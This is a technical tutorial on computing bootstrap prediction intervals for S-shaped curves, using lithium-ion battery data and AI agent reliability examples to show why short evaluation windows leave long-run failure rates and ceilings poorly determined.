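# Bootstrap prediction intervals for S-shaped curves: what short tests can certify about the long-run reliability of AI systems

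## What does it mean to forecast reliability from a short test?

Forecasting reliability means estimating how often a system will fail in later use from how it behaved during a limited test. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, to handle customer requests. The company watches the agent for two weeks, during which it handles 100 requests a day and gets 28 of the 1,400 wrong, a failure rate of 2%. The company wants to know the failure rate a year after launch. A common approach is to fit a curve, usually one that levels off, to the two weeks of data and read its value at day 365. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulating the test many times, is then used to put an interval around that value.

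Engineers faced this kind of question long before AI agents existed. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a fleet of nuclear steam generators with 20,000 heat-exchanger tubes. Inspectors found one cracked tube in the first year, another in the second and six more in the third, and the task was to give a range for the number of further cracks by the end of the tenth year. In another case, 80 of 10,000 units of a product failed within 48 months, and management wanted a forecast for the next 12 months. The product forecast ends at 1.25 times the length of the record and the tube forecast at a little over three times, while the agent's owner wants one that ends at 26 times.

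### Reliability, window and horizon

NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: an item is reliable if it can do what is asked of it "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". As a number, reliability is the probability that the item does this. This probability depends heavily on the period. If the agent fails on each request with probability 2%, independently of the others, it gets through ten requests without a failure with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. For a full day of 100 requests, the probability is about 13%. A claim that the agent is "98% reliable" is therefore incomplete without the amount of work it covers.

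The definition of failure matters as much. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count unacceptable processes as failures, as well as wrong outcomes. An agent therefore fails if it answers a customer correctly but opens a file without permission to do so. An agent succeeds if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Under such rules, the owner's count of 28 failures could become 15 or 60 with no change in the agent.

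The evaluation window is the range in which the evaluator collected data, here days 1 to 14. The deployment horizon is the later point for which someone makes a claim, here day 365, and it must lie on the same axis as the window. The unit is the thing whose performance the evaluator follows, such as a battery, a vehicle, an AI model, or one deployed copy of an agent.

### Three axes of extrapolation

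"Long-run" can refer to any of the three axes along which people extrapolate reliability: the length of a single task, the exposure a deployed system accumulates, and calendar time across successive models.

A forecast along the task-length axis estimates how success falls as tasks get longer, either in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the reliability function from engineering, R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is a constant failure rate, but takes t to be task duration. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses the step-by-step counterpart of that function, a geometric law, to project measured per-step reliability onto other task lengths. The projected success rate is 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. Each point on this axis comes from a different task, so no unit ages along it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, explains on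 its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

The owner's question concerns the exposure axis, meaning the amount of use a system has had, which Pan and colleagues would measure in miles, task-hours or tool calls. The same unit stays in service, and its condition can change even if nobody retrains the model. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated deployments of 50 sessions in which agents had to recall facts from earlier conversations. One memory design stores the raw history and searches it for relevant passages. Its accuracy on facts still in the store fell by 0.37 between session 8 and session 50, because similar entries had crowded out the right ones. A test that ended at session 8 would have missed this decline, which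 was equally large with an older and a newer OpenAI model.

On the calendar axis, each point is a different model, and capability and reliability can improve at very different rates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly getting better at capabilities relevant to AI research and development. Reliability has improved more slowly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their overall score averages how consistently an agent behaves on repeated runs, how well it withstands rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how closely its stated confidence matches its results. The score rose moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general assistant tasks.

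An accurate forecast along one axis is no evidence for a forecast along another, because one axis varies the task, another the condition of one unit, and another the model itself. An agent that clears its memory after every request may keep a constant failure rate for years and still fail most tasks of 100 steps. Progress on the calendar axis can even worsen results on the exposure axis. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory at session 30 and found that a stronger model could lose more of the stored facts when it took over a memory that rewrites itself. An owner who expects fewer failures at day 365 because next year's models will be better is forecasting along the calendar axis instead of the exposure axis, and for a different unit.

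### The logistic curve

The curve that evaluators fit is often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that changes slowly, then fast, then levels off. The commonest is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/s))

Here, t is the position on the chosen axis and f(t) is the success rate at that position. The curve levels off at the ceiling L. The inflection point m is where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten, and the success rate there is L/2. The parameter s sets how quickly the curve rises, with the climb from 12% to 88% of L taking a stretch of length 4s centred on m. With L = 0.98, m = 10 days and s = 4 days, the success rate is 0.49 on day 10, 0.72 on day 14 and 0.97 on day 30.

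A failure rate that improves with use needs the same curve turned over:

g(t) = c + (a − c) / (1 + exp((t − m)/s))

Here a is the high early level and c is the floor, which has the same role as the ceiling in a rising curve. The failure rate is halfway between them at m. If m and s are days or weeks, the last term is nearly zero by day 365, and the forecast is nearly c. A one-year forecast from such a curve is in effect an estimate of the floor, which the owner has not yet observed. The curve can also rise towards a ceiling, as the failure rate would for an agent that ages.

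Applied work often adds terms to the basic formula. Johnen, Pitzen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling long-term capacity degradation of lithium-ion batteries*, subtract a straight line and a logistic term from a battery's initial capacity. Their batteries lost capacity steadily until about 80% of the initial value remained, then quickly until about 30% remained, then slowly again.

There are two common reasons to expect levelling off. First, a success rate cannot exceed 1, so a rising curve has to flatten somewhere. Second, frequent faults tend to show up early, so later repairs usually improve reliability less. Engineers call the improvement from finding and removing faults "reliability growth", and Pan and colleagues extend the term to AI by treating retraining, policy revisions and tighter controls as repairs.

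Neither reason determines the level of the plateau. Ceilings of 0.98 and 0.999 are both consistent with the arithmetic, but at 100 requests a day the first means two failures a day and the second means one every ten days. A plateau may also be caused by the test. METR (2026) points out that broken or mislabelled tasks could hold a benchmark's scores at 98%, which would hide any difference between a model that is right 98.5% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time. Repair doesn't determine the floor either, because the floor depends on faults that nobody has found yet and on new ones that the repairs introduce. And when the data cover only the early part of the rise, METR warns, small differences between data sets can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

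### Intervals and coverage

A single forecast needs a range, and the right kind depends on what the owner wants to know. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the agent's underlying failure rate. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the number of failures next Tuesday, so it must also allow for random variation that day.

Suppose the underlying failure rate is constant. With 28 failures in 1,400 requests, the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,400), or roughly 1.3% to 2.7%. For one future day of 100 requests, a suitable prediction interval is 0 to 5 failures, or 0% to 5%. If the owner had watched for 140 days and seen the same failure rate, the confidence interval would have narrowed to between 1.8% and 2.2%. The prediction interval would still have been 0 to 5 failures, because more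 data make the estimate of the average more precise but don't reduce the variation from day to day.

Differences between units widen prediction intervals in the same way. When Johnen and colleagues used data from all 48 of their batteries instead of one, the confidence intervals for the expected capacity narrowed, but the prediction intervals widened because batteries from the same batch aged differently. An owner who plans to launch fifty copies of the agent, each with its own memory and customers, should expect a similar effect on the intervals.

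Coverage is how often, over repeated use, a method's intervals contain the values they are meant to contain. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call a method exact if its coverage equals the stated level, conservative if its coverage is at least that level, and asymptotically correct if its coverage approaches that level as the data grow. The interval of 0 to 5 failures is conservative. It contains the number of failures on about 98% of future days, whereas 0 to 4 would do so on slightly fewer than 95%. Failures come in whole numbers, so there is no interval between these two. An interval is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated level.

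Coverage in this sense is a property of the method, averaged over all the data sets that the test might have produced. The interval from the owner's two weeks may have a much better or worse chance of being right. In their work on future failures, Tian and colleagues also studied a popular shortcut that treats the fitted parameters as the true ones. They proved that when the evaluator predicts the future of the same units that were observed, as in the owner's case, the shortcut's coverage misses the stated level no matter how many units are observed.

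The bootstrap accounts for that parameter uncertainty. In the parametric version, the evaluator treats the fitted curve as the truth, uses it to simulate many new two-week records with realistic scatter, and fits a fresh curve to each. The closer together these refitted curves are at day 365, the better the original test constrained the forecast. Their spread gives a confidence interval, and adding the scatter of a future observation gives a prediction interval. However, every simulated record comes from the same family of curves, so the refitted curves can agree closely and still all be wrong if the agent's failure rate follows some other shape after day 14.

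### What "certify" can mean

A developer who says that a test certifies an agent's reliability could be making any of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

The most modest claim covers only the tested range, for example that the failure rate was between 1.3% and 2.7% from day 1 to day 14, on this mix of requests and with this configuration. Ordinary statistics can support that claim, but it also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Pan and colleagues hold that the evidence stays valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. A new prompt, model or tool requires retesting whatever it affects.

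A statement conditional on a model can extend beyond the test period. For example, if the failure rate follows a logistic curve with a floor, the scatter around the curve is of the assumed kind, and days 15 to 365 follow the same curve as days 1 to 14, then the interval has 95% coverage at day 365. Bootstrap intervals for extrapolated curves are claims of this type. Johnen and colleagues caution that their own intervals may perform worse if any of the model's assumptions fails. The 95% accounts for uncertainty within the model but not for the chance that the model is wrong.

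An unconditional guarantee would be that the failure rate at day 365 will be below 1%, whatever happens in between. Two weeks of data cannot support this at any sample size, because a supplier might change a tool's interface on day 200 and push the failure rate to 10% without affecting the data from the first 14 days. Safety-critical industries come closest to requiring such guarantees, and they do not rely on an average failure rate alone. According to Rabanser and colleagues, certification in fields such as aviation and nuclear power requires a system to behave consistently, have failures of bounded severity, and degrade predictably under stress. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while a two-week test covers only 336 hours of continuous operation.

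## How is a bootstrap prediction interval for a sigmoid computed?

Johnen and colleagues describe the full parametric bootstrap procedure for lithium-ion batteries, whose capacity shrinks with repeated charging and discharging. Capacity is the charge a full battery holds, in ampere-hours (Ah).

### The curve and its fit

Their curve is a straight decline minus a logistic drop:

f(x) = β₁ − β₂x − β₃ / (1 + exp(−(x − β₄)/β₅)) + β₃ / (1 + exp(β₄/β₅))

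Here x is the number of charging cycles, in thousands. The parameter β₁ is the initial capacity, and β₂ is roughly the loss per thousand cycles during the early, steady phase. The logistic drop has total size β₃ and is steepest at the inflection point β₄. The parameter β₅ sets how many cycles the drop takes. The last term is a small constant that makes f(0) equal to β₁.

For one battery, whose data cover both bends of the curve, the estimates were β₁ = 1.82, β₂ = 0.20, β₃ = 1.06, β₄ = 1.72 and β₅ = 0.21. These give a fitted capacity of 1.82 Ah at the start, 1.59 Ah after 1,000 cycles, 0.95 Ah at the inflection point (1,720 cycles) and 0.58 Ah after 2,000 cycles. The logistic part then levels off, but the straight decline continues, so the curve keeps falling. It reaches zero at about 3,800 cycles and then becomes negative, which is impossible for a real battery.

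Johnen and colleagues fit the curve by choosing the five parameter values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the measurements. No formula gives all five at once, but for any fixed β₄ and β₅, the curve is linear in β₁, β₂ and β₃, so ordinary linear regression gives the best values of those three in closed form. The computer therefore has to search only over β₄ and β₅.

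That search is still difficult because there are many local minima, pairs of β₄ and β₅ that fit better than all their neighbours but worse than the best pair elsewhere. Johnen and colleagues run three search routines in sequence, each starting from the previous one's result. The first two, a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing, search widely, and a standard least-squares solver then refines the fit. *GrowthPredict* (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024), a software toolbox for forecasting epidemics with similar growth curves, instead starts the search from many random points.

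A bootstrap repeats the fit hundreds or thousands of times, so even a search that rarely fails will probably fail several times. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, mention that earlier researchers had to discard 4.2% of their bootstrap estimates because the search had stopped in the wrong place. A few such failures can badly distort a standard deviation, but they have much less effect on quantiles, the values below which a given share of the results lie.

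### The bootstrap, step by step

The statistical model is that each measurement equals the curve plus independent, normally distributed noise of constant size. For a 95% interval at some later point x₀, the procedure is:

1. Fit the curve to the n measurements. Estimate the noise variance σ̂² as the sum of squared gaps divided by n − 5, because the fit has used up five parameters.
2. Simulate a new record. At each of the original cycle numbers, take the fitted capacity and add a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ̂.
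3. Refit the curve to the simulated record. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 refitted curves.
4. For the confidence interval, read every refitted curve at x₀ and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.
5. For the prediction interval, combine each refitted curve with fresh noise draws ε and calculate the prediction errors e = f_refit(x₀) − (f_fit(x₀) + ε). If ℓ and u are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these errors, the interval runs from f_fit(x₀) − u to f_fit(x₀) − ℓ.

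Step 5 uses the errors of the refits to estimate the error of the original fit, which the evaluator can't measure because the truth is unknown. In the simulations, the original fit is the truth, so the error of each refit can be calculated. Each refit also uses only one noisy record, as the original fit did. The evaluator subtracts the upper quantile to get the lower limit because a positive e is an overestimate. If the refits tend to predict too much, the real value is probably below the original prediction.

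The formula Johnen and colleagues published for step 5 differs only in centring the interval on a refitted curve instead of the original fit. This is almost certainly a misprint, since there are 1,000 refitted curves and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, construct the same kind of errors for linear regression and centre the interval on the original fit.

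### A worked example

For the battery above, the fitted capacity at 2,000 cycles is 0.58 Ah. This example uses invented standard deviations of 0.020 Ah for the noise and 0.015 Ah for the 1,000 refitted curves at that point. If one refit gives 0.60 Ah and the fresh noise draw is −0.01 Ah, the simulated measurement is 0.58 − 0.01 = 0.57 Ah and the prediction error is 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03 Ah.

If the refits are roughly normally distributed, the confidence interval is 0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.015, or 0.55 to 0.61 Ah. The prediction errors combine both sources of variation, so their standard deviation is √(0.015² + 0.020²) = 0.025 Ah. The prediction interval is 0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or 0.53 to 0.63 Ah.

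In the example, the misprint would centre the prediction interval on the refit's value of 0.60 Ah, giving 0.55 to 0.65 Ah. Over many repetitions, intervals centred on a randomly chosen refit would contain about 91% of new measurements instead of 95%, because they add the refit's error to the original fit's error. Far beyond the data, where parameter error is usually much larger than noise, the share would approach 83%.

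Leaving out the fresh noise is a bigger mistake. Chowell and colleagues describe taking the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the refitted curves and calling the result a 95% prediction interval, and they don't mention fresh noise at that step. In the battery example, this would give 0.55 to 0.61 Ah, which is the confidence interval and would contain only about 76% of new measurements.

### The delta-method formula

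An older approach, the delta method, needs no simulation. It treats the curve as if it were linear in its parameters close to the fitted values, and then applies the standard formulas for linear regression:

confidence interval: f(x₀) ± t σ̂ √h

prediction interval: f(x₀) ± t σ̂ √(1 + h)

where h = gᵀ(FᵀF)⁻¹g

The vector g holds the five partial derivatives of f at x₀, which measure how much the prediction changes when each parameter changes slightly. For the battery at 2,000 cycles, an error of 20 cycles in the inflection point changes the prediction by about 0.017 Ah. The matrix F holds the same derivatives at the n measured points, so h is large when the prediction depends on parameters that the data constrain poorly. The 1 in the second formula accounts for the noise in the new measurement. The multiplier t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 5 degrees of freedom,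 and is close to 1.96 when n is large.

In the worked example, √h is 0.015/0.020 = 0.75. That battery had 18 measurements, so t is 2.16 and the prediction interval is 0.58 ± 0.054 Ah, about 10% wider than the bootstrap interval. It is wider because t allows for error in σ̂, while the simulations treat σ̂ as the true noise level.

The formula also shows how an interval behaves far from the data. For a straight line, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Analysis of Linear Shock Compression Data* (Bernstein, Myint and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the fitted value grows with the squared distance from the average of the measured points. The battery curve also has a straight-line term, so its intervals eventually keep widening too. But if the agent's failure-rate curve flattens to a true floor within the first few weeks, every later forecast estimates the same floor, and the interval for the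 average failure rate is practically as wide on day 100 as on day 365. The interval's width does not reflect the chance that someone changes the agent or its tools, which keeps growing over those 265 days.

Johnen and colleagues drew both kinds of interval for a single battery and for all 48 batteries together, and found them nearly identical. This shows that the linear approximation was good enough for their curve and data, and that the simulation was probably implemented correctly. The agreement is not evidence that the intervals are right, because both methods use the same curve, the same normal noise and the same estimate of σ. When they cut every record off at 50% of initial capacity, the two kinds of interval still agreed, but both failed.

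### Other ways to simulate the data

The method described so far is a parametric bootstrap, since it draws the noise from an assumed distribution. If the noise isn't normal, the evaluator can instead resample the residuals, which are the gaps between the original measurements and the fitted curve. Each simulated measurement is the fitted value plus a residual drawn at random, with repeats allowed. Occasional large errors in the real data will therefore appear about as often in the simulations.

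Residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors because fitting pulls the curve towards the data. In small samples, this makes the intervals too narrow. One remedy, which Zhang and Politis describe, is to leave out each measurement in turn, refit the curve to the rest, and use the gap between the omitted measurement and the refitted curve as its residual.

Residual resampling still assumes that the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution. Pooled battery records violate this assumption, because a battery that ages quickly lies below the common curve for most of its later measurements. Resampling whole units avoids the problem. The evaluator draws 48 batteries at random with replacement from the original 48, keeps each battery's record intact, and refits the curve to the new collection. The spread of the refits then reflects the differences between batteries. This method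 needs a reasonable number of units and can't be used with only one.

Resampling works less well when a few observations carry most of the information. A resample of ten measurements omits any particular one about 35% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues fitted a line to 144 measurements of shock waves in copper and found that one extreme point noticeably widened the bootstrap distribution of the slope, because some resamples omitted it. For a sigmoid, the latest measurements are likely to have this influence, since they may be the only ones that show the curve flattening.

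Reliability data often have the same problem in a more severe form, with thousands of units and only a handful of failures. *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaces resampling with random weights. Ordinary resampling weights each unit by the number of times it was drawn, which is often zero. The fractional method gives every unit a positive fractional weight, such as 0.2 or 2.5, with an average of 1, and fits the model to the weighted data, so every failure is included in every fit.

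Resampling and random weighting were compared on data from 1,703 aircraft engines, six of which had failed, and 1,940 rocket motors, three of which had failed. Both methods were used to compute intervals for the Weibull shape parameter, which describes how steeply the failure rate rises with age. For the engines, the upper limit of the 95% interval was 6.54 with resampling and 4.40 with random weights. For the rocket motors, resampling gave an interval from 1 to 10,000, which is too wide to be useful, while random weights gave 2.8 to 22.9. About 5% of resamples of the rocket data contain no failures and many others contain only one, so they provide almost no information for the fit. The random-weight interval is still wide because changing the weights doesn't add any failures to the data.

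Random weights also help when the record-keeping is hard to simulate. Gotwalt and colleagues describe a forecast for 710 power transformers, 62 of which had failed. The owner had no records of units removed before 1980, so a parametric bootstrap would have needed a model of how transformers entered and left the records. With random weights, the evaluator could reuse the records as they were.

### Pass/fail data

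An AI agent's results are usually successes and failures, for which normal noise is a poor choice. At a failure rate of 2% and 100 requests a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so normal noise would make it negative on about 8% of simulated days. The natural alternative is to draw each day's number of failures from a binomial distribution, using the fitted curve's failure probability for that day. The computer then refits the curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the simulated counts most probable.

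Wichmann and Hill developed this approach for experiments on perception, in which a sigmoid relates the strength of a signal to the proportion of correct answers. They considered simulating from the observed proportions, but preferred the fitted curve because each observed proportion is a noisy sample. The difference is largest at high reliability. If an agent gets all 100 requests right on some day, simulating from the observed proportion will never produce a failure for that day, but simulating from a fitted failure rate of 1% will produce at least one failure in 63% of the simulated records.

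To compute the prediction interval, the evaluator can take the failure probability at the later date from each refitted curve and use it to draw a future number of failures. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these draws are the interval's limits. Tian and colleagues call this the direct bootstrap, and they also describe a calibrated version that corrects some of its coverage error. If the agent's owner assumes a constant failure rate, the draws for one future day still give an interval of 0 to 5 failures, because uncertainty about the rate adds only about 7% to the variance of the daily count. The refits would matter much more for a curve whose floor is unknown.

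All these simulations start from the fitted parameters, so they are reliable only if the spread of the refits would be about the same at the true parameters. Wichmann and Hill call this the bridging assumption. They propose testing it by repeating the whole bootstrap from eight other plausible sets of parameters near the fitted one and reporting the widest of the nine intervals. In their simulations with 240 trials or fewer, some nearby parameters gave intervals more than three times as wide as the original when no test point had an expected success rate of 95% or more. Designs that included such a point were far more stable. An evaluator who has no data near the plateau has reason to distrust even the reported width of the interval.

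### What the interval leaves out

The evaluator's choice of curve affects the interval even when the candidates fit the data about equally well. Wichmann and Hill compared four common sigmoids that were indistinguishable for practical purposes. Near the midpoint, the intervals hardly depended on which one they fitted. But for the signal strength at which the underlying curve had completed only 20% of its rise, one sigmoid gave an interval nearly twice as wide as another in one design with 120 trials. A deployment forecast usually concerns the far end of a curve, where there may be no data, so the effect could well be larger there.

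Dependence between errors can matter just as much. *pintervals (2026)*, which describes a software package for prediction intervals, lists roughly independent, identically distributed errors among the conditions for bootstrap intervals to reach their stated coverage. Suppose that requests on the same day share some causes of failure, such as a slow database, so that any two have a correlation of 0.01. With 100 requests a day, this correlation doubles the variance of the estimated failure rate. The owner's 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 2.7% should then widen to about 1.0% to 3.0%. A binomial bootstrap would leave out this extra variance, but resampling whole days would include some of it.

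An interval based on one battery or one copy of an agent leaves out differences between units. Pooling data from several units includes these differences, but only as extra noise of constant size, whereas units usually differ more as they age. Changes in conditions are even harder to include. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models (2025)* points out that intervals from resampled residuals assume that past residuals represent future errors. A change of tools or model can break that assumption.

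The table below applies to the parametric bootstrap of Johnen and colleagues.

| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Reason or possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a new measurement | Yes, in the prediction interval only | Step 5 adds fresh noise draws |
| Error in the curve's parameters | Yes | The refitted curves differ from one another |
| Error in the estimated noise level | Mostly no | The simulations treat σ̂ as exact; the delta method allows for it through t |
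| Wrong curve | No | Every refit uses the same formula; fitting other curves reveals some of the risk |
| Dependent errors | No | The simulated errors are independent; resampling whole units or days keeps some of the dependence |
| Differences between units | No with one unit; partly with pooled data | Pooling treats the differences as noise of constant size |
| Changed conditions | No | The simulations repeat the conditions of the test; new conditions need new data |

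## Why can a short window leave the ceiling undetermined?

A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine it. The ceiling of a logistic curve often is not identifiable from a short window, because the early part of the curve looks nearly the same whatever the ceiling is. The fitted parameters from which the bootstrap simulates may therefore be almost arbitrary after a short test.

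### Early data determine the growth rate

When t is well below m, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula is small beside the exponential term, so

f(t) ≈ L exp(−m/s) × exp(t/s)

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope 1/s and intercept ln L − m/s. The measurements therefore determine s and one combination of L and m. Any ceiling L is possible if the inflection point m moves with it. For example, doubling L and delaying m by s × ln 2, or about 0.69s, leaves the line unchanged.

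A curve with L = 1, m = 10 and s = 2 has a value of 0.0474 at t = 4, and one with L = 2, m = 11.39 and s = 2 has a value of 0.0486. Their values are 0.50 and 0.67 at t = 10, and 0.99 and 1.97 at t = 20. A success rate can't exceed 1, but halving both curves gives two possible success rates with ceilings of 0.5 and 1. Even an evaluator who knew that one of these two was correct would need about 270,000 requests at t = 4 for an even chance of rejecting the wrong one at the usual 5% level.

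The logistic formula can be rearranged as f(t) = E(t) × (1 − f(t)/L), where E(t) is the pure exponential above. The ceiling L affects the data only through the last factor, which *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) calls the damping term. At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is 5% below the exponential, and a curve with twice the ceiling is 2.5% below it. At the inflection point, the shortfall is 50%.

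The same data can estimate one parameter well and another poorly. In an example of logistic growth, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) compares measurements from the early and middle parts of the curve with the same number spread over the whole curve. The early and middle measurements gave a tighter confidence region for the growth rate and starting size, but an extremely wide one for the ceiling. A precise estimate of s therefore doesn't imply a precise forecast.

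The same applies to a failure rate that falls to a floor. Before the inflection point, g(t) ≈ a − (a − c) exp(−m/s) exp(t/s), so the data determine the initial level a and the start of the decline, but not the floor c. If an agent starts at a failure rate of 2.1%, a decline to 1.1% can begin in almost the same way as a decline to 0.1% with a later inflection point.

### How much noise hides the difference

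In practice the evaluator estimates all three parameters, so changes in m and s can compensate for a wrong ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 1, as in the first curve above, and the evaluator measures once at each of t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best-fitting curve with a ceiling of 2 has m = 11.54 and s = 2.03, and it stays within 0.00006 of the true curve at all five points.

The table shows how small the noise must be, with one measurement per unit of time, for a 95% test to have a 50% chance of rejecting a ceiling of 2.

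| Last measurement | Height of the true curve there | Largest tolerable noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 4 | 5% of the ceiling | 0.00004 |
| t = 7 | 18% | 0.001 |
| t = 10 (inflection point) | 50% | 0.012 |
| t = 14 | 88% | 0.09 |

With a noise level of 0.01, the evaluator would need roughly 50,000 repeats of every measurement if the window ended at t = 4, but only one of each if it ended at t = 10. Extending the window therefore helps far more than repeating the early measurements.

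Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, drew a rule of thumb from about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. (A later article, Modis (2007), *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence level as 95%.) But nobody can tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. The fit is a poor guide to this. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis also reports a general bias towards low ceilings, and compensates by fitting the curve with several weightings of the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

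### Battery records cut short

Johnen and colleagues fitted four versions of their sigmoid to the same six measurements from one battery. The sums of squared errors were all between 0.0011 and 0.0014, but the curves differed widely after the last point, and one fell to zero without levelling off. The close fits were to be expected because the formula has five parameters and there were only six points. Different curves can fit a record of AI progress equally well for the same reason.

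They also took batteries with full records, discarded the later measurements, and refitted the curves. For the battery in the worked example, the estimated size of the drop, β₃, was 1.06 Ah with all the data, 0.41 Ah with only the measurements above 50% of initial capacity, and 0.00 Ah with only those above 80%.

These errors change the forecast substantially. At 2,000 cycles, the full fit gives 0.58 Ah. The published parameters for the 50% cut-off give about 0.93 Ah, and those for the 80% cut-off give 1.34 Ah, because that curve is a straight line. On the full fit, the battery's inflection point is at 52% of its initial capacity, so the record cut off at 50% ended almost exactly there. With this five-parameter curve and this number of measurements, reaching the inflection point was not enough to reproduce the full fit's forecast.

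Including all 48 batteries in the fit did not solve the problem. The estimated drop still went from 1.03 to 0.36 to 0.02 Ah, because every record stopped at the same level. Johnen and colleagues advise against extrapolating a single battery's curve unless its data extend past the inflection point. A complete record from another battery may supply the missing shape.

### Intervals that explode

When the data barely constrain the ceiling, many combinations of L and m fit about equally well. Sandberg and colleagues plot the fitting error for each combination and find a long trench of nearly equal values. A little noise can move the best fit far along the trench, so the bootstrap's refits scatter along it too.

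The earlier example was a curve with a ceiling of 1, measured at t = 0 to 7 with noise of 0.01. If the evaluator simulated data from the true curve, roughly a third of the refits would have no finite ceiling, because by chance the simulated points would bend no more than an exponential does. An exponential fitted to this window reaches about 60 at t = 20, where the true curve is at 0.99, so the upper limit of a 95% interval there would be enormous.

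Such an interval is useless for planning, but it alerts the evaluator to the problem. Its exact limits mean little because they depend on where the search routine stops and which ceilings the software permits.

### Intervals that are falsely narrow

The opposite failure is harder to notice. Johnen and colleagues require all five parameters to be positive, so an estimated drop of 0.00 lies on the boundary of the permitted range. At that boundary the curve has no bend, so β₄ and β₅ no longer affect it. The parametric bootstrap then simulates every record from a straight line, and if the refits are nearly straight too, they agree closely with one another.

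Suppose the evaluator has ten evenly spaced measurements up to 1,250 cycles, about where this battery reached 80% of its capacity, with the same 0.02 Ah noise as in the earlier example. If every refit is a straight line, the 95% prediction interval at 2,000 cycles runs from about 1.28 to 1.40 Ah, far above the 0.58 Ah in the full record. The interval is narrow because the simulations contain no drop, and the original record contained too little of the drop for them to reproduce it.

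Even when the model is correct, the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable if a parameter's true value is on the boundary of its allowed range. *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (Andrews, 2000) illustrates this with a mean that cannot be negative. The estimate is the sample average, or zero if the average is negative. If the true mean is zero, half of all samples give an estimate of exactly zero and none give an estimate below zero.

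Suppose the evaluator's one sample gives an estimate one standard error above zero. The bootstrap treats that estimate as the true mean, so only 16% of its refits land on zero, instead of half. Half of the refits also fall below the estimate, whereas real estimates can never fall below the true mean when it is zero. A larger sample doesn't help, because the standard error shrinks along with the estimate, and the estimate's distance from zero in standard errors remains just as random.

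The resulting intervals can contain the true value more or less often than stated. In this example, Andrews (1997), in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, found that bootstrap percentile intervals contain the true mean more often than stated. Wang, Marriott and Li (2017), in *Asymptotic coverage probabilities of bootstrap percentile confidence intervals for constrained parameters*, found that a nominal 90% interval has 95% coverage. They also studied two groups where the mean of the first cannot exceed that of the second. Intervals for the difference between the means were still conservative, but coverage for the individual means could fall well below 90%. A deployment forecast depends on several parameters, so an evaluator can't assume that boundary errors will make it conservative.

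Wang and colleagues measure closeness to the boundary relative to the sampling error. A short window makes the sampling error of the drop large, so even a drop that will later remove more than half of a battery's capacity can count as close to zero. *Uniformly Valid Inference Under Interactive and High-Dimensional Constraints* (2026) notes that two common alternative resampling schemes, which draw smaller samples from the data, also fail to control error rates reliably near a boundary. Newer methods can do so when the constraints take certain forms, but they don't supply the missing late measurements.

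The refits can reveal some of these problems. Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, test whether a small number of bootstrap estimates follow a normal distribution, as standard theory predicts when the data are informative and no parameter is near a boundary. They applied the test to a published study of oil prices that had passed the usual check for weak identification. The bootstrap estimates were clearly not normal, and the test rejected the standard assumptions. For the shortened battery record, the evaluator should examine the refitted drop sizes, which would pile up at or near zero. The forecasts at 2,000 cycles could still look normally distributed, because they would all come from similar straight lines.

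### Bounds and priors

An evaluator can keep an interval from exploding by capping the ceiling, L. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so 1 is a valid cap. But if the true ceiling is 0.5 and the window ends as early as in the exploding example, about two in five refits would put the ceiling at exactly 1. The interval's upper limit would then be 1, which the evaluator already knew to be the maximum before the test. If the evaluator fixes L at 1 rather than capping it there, every refit is close to 1 at a distant enough horizon, and the confidence interval has almost no width. Fixing L at 0.98 would give an equally narrow interval around 0.98.

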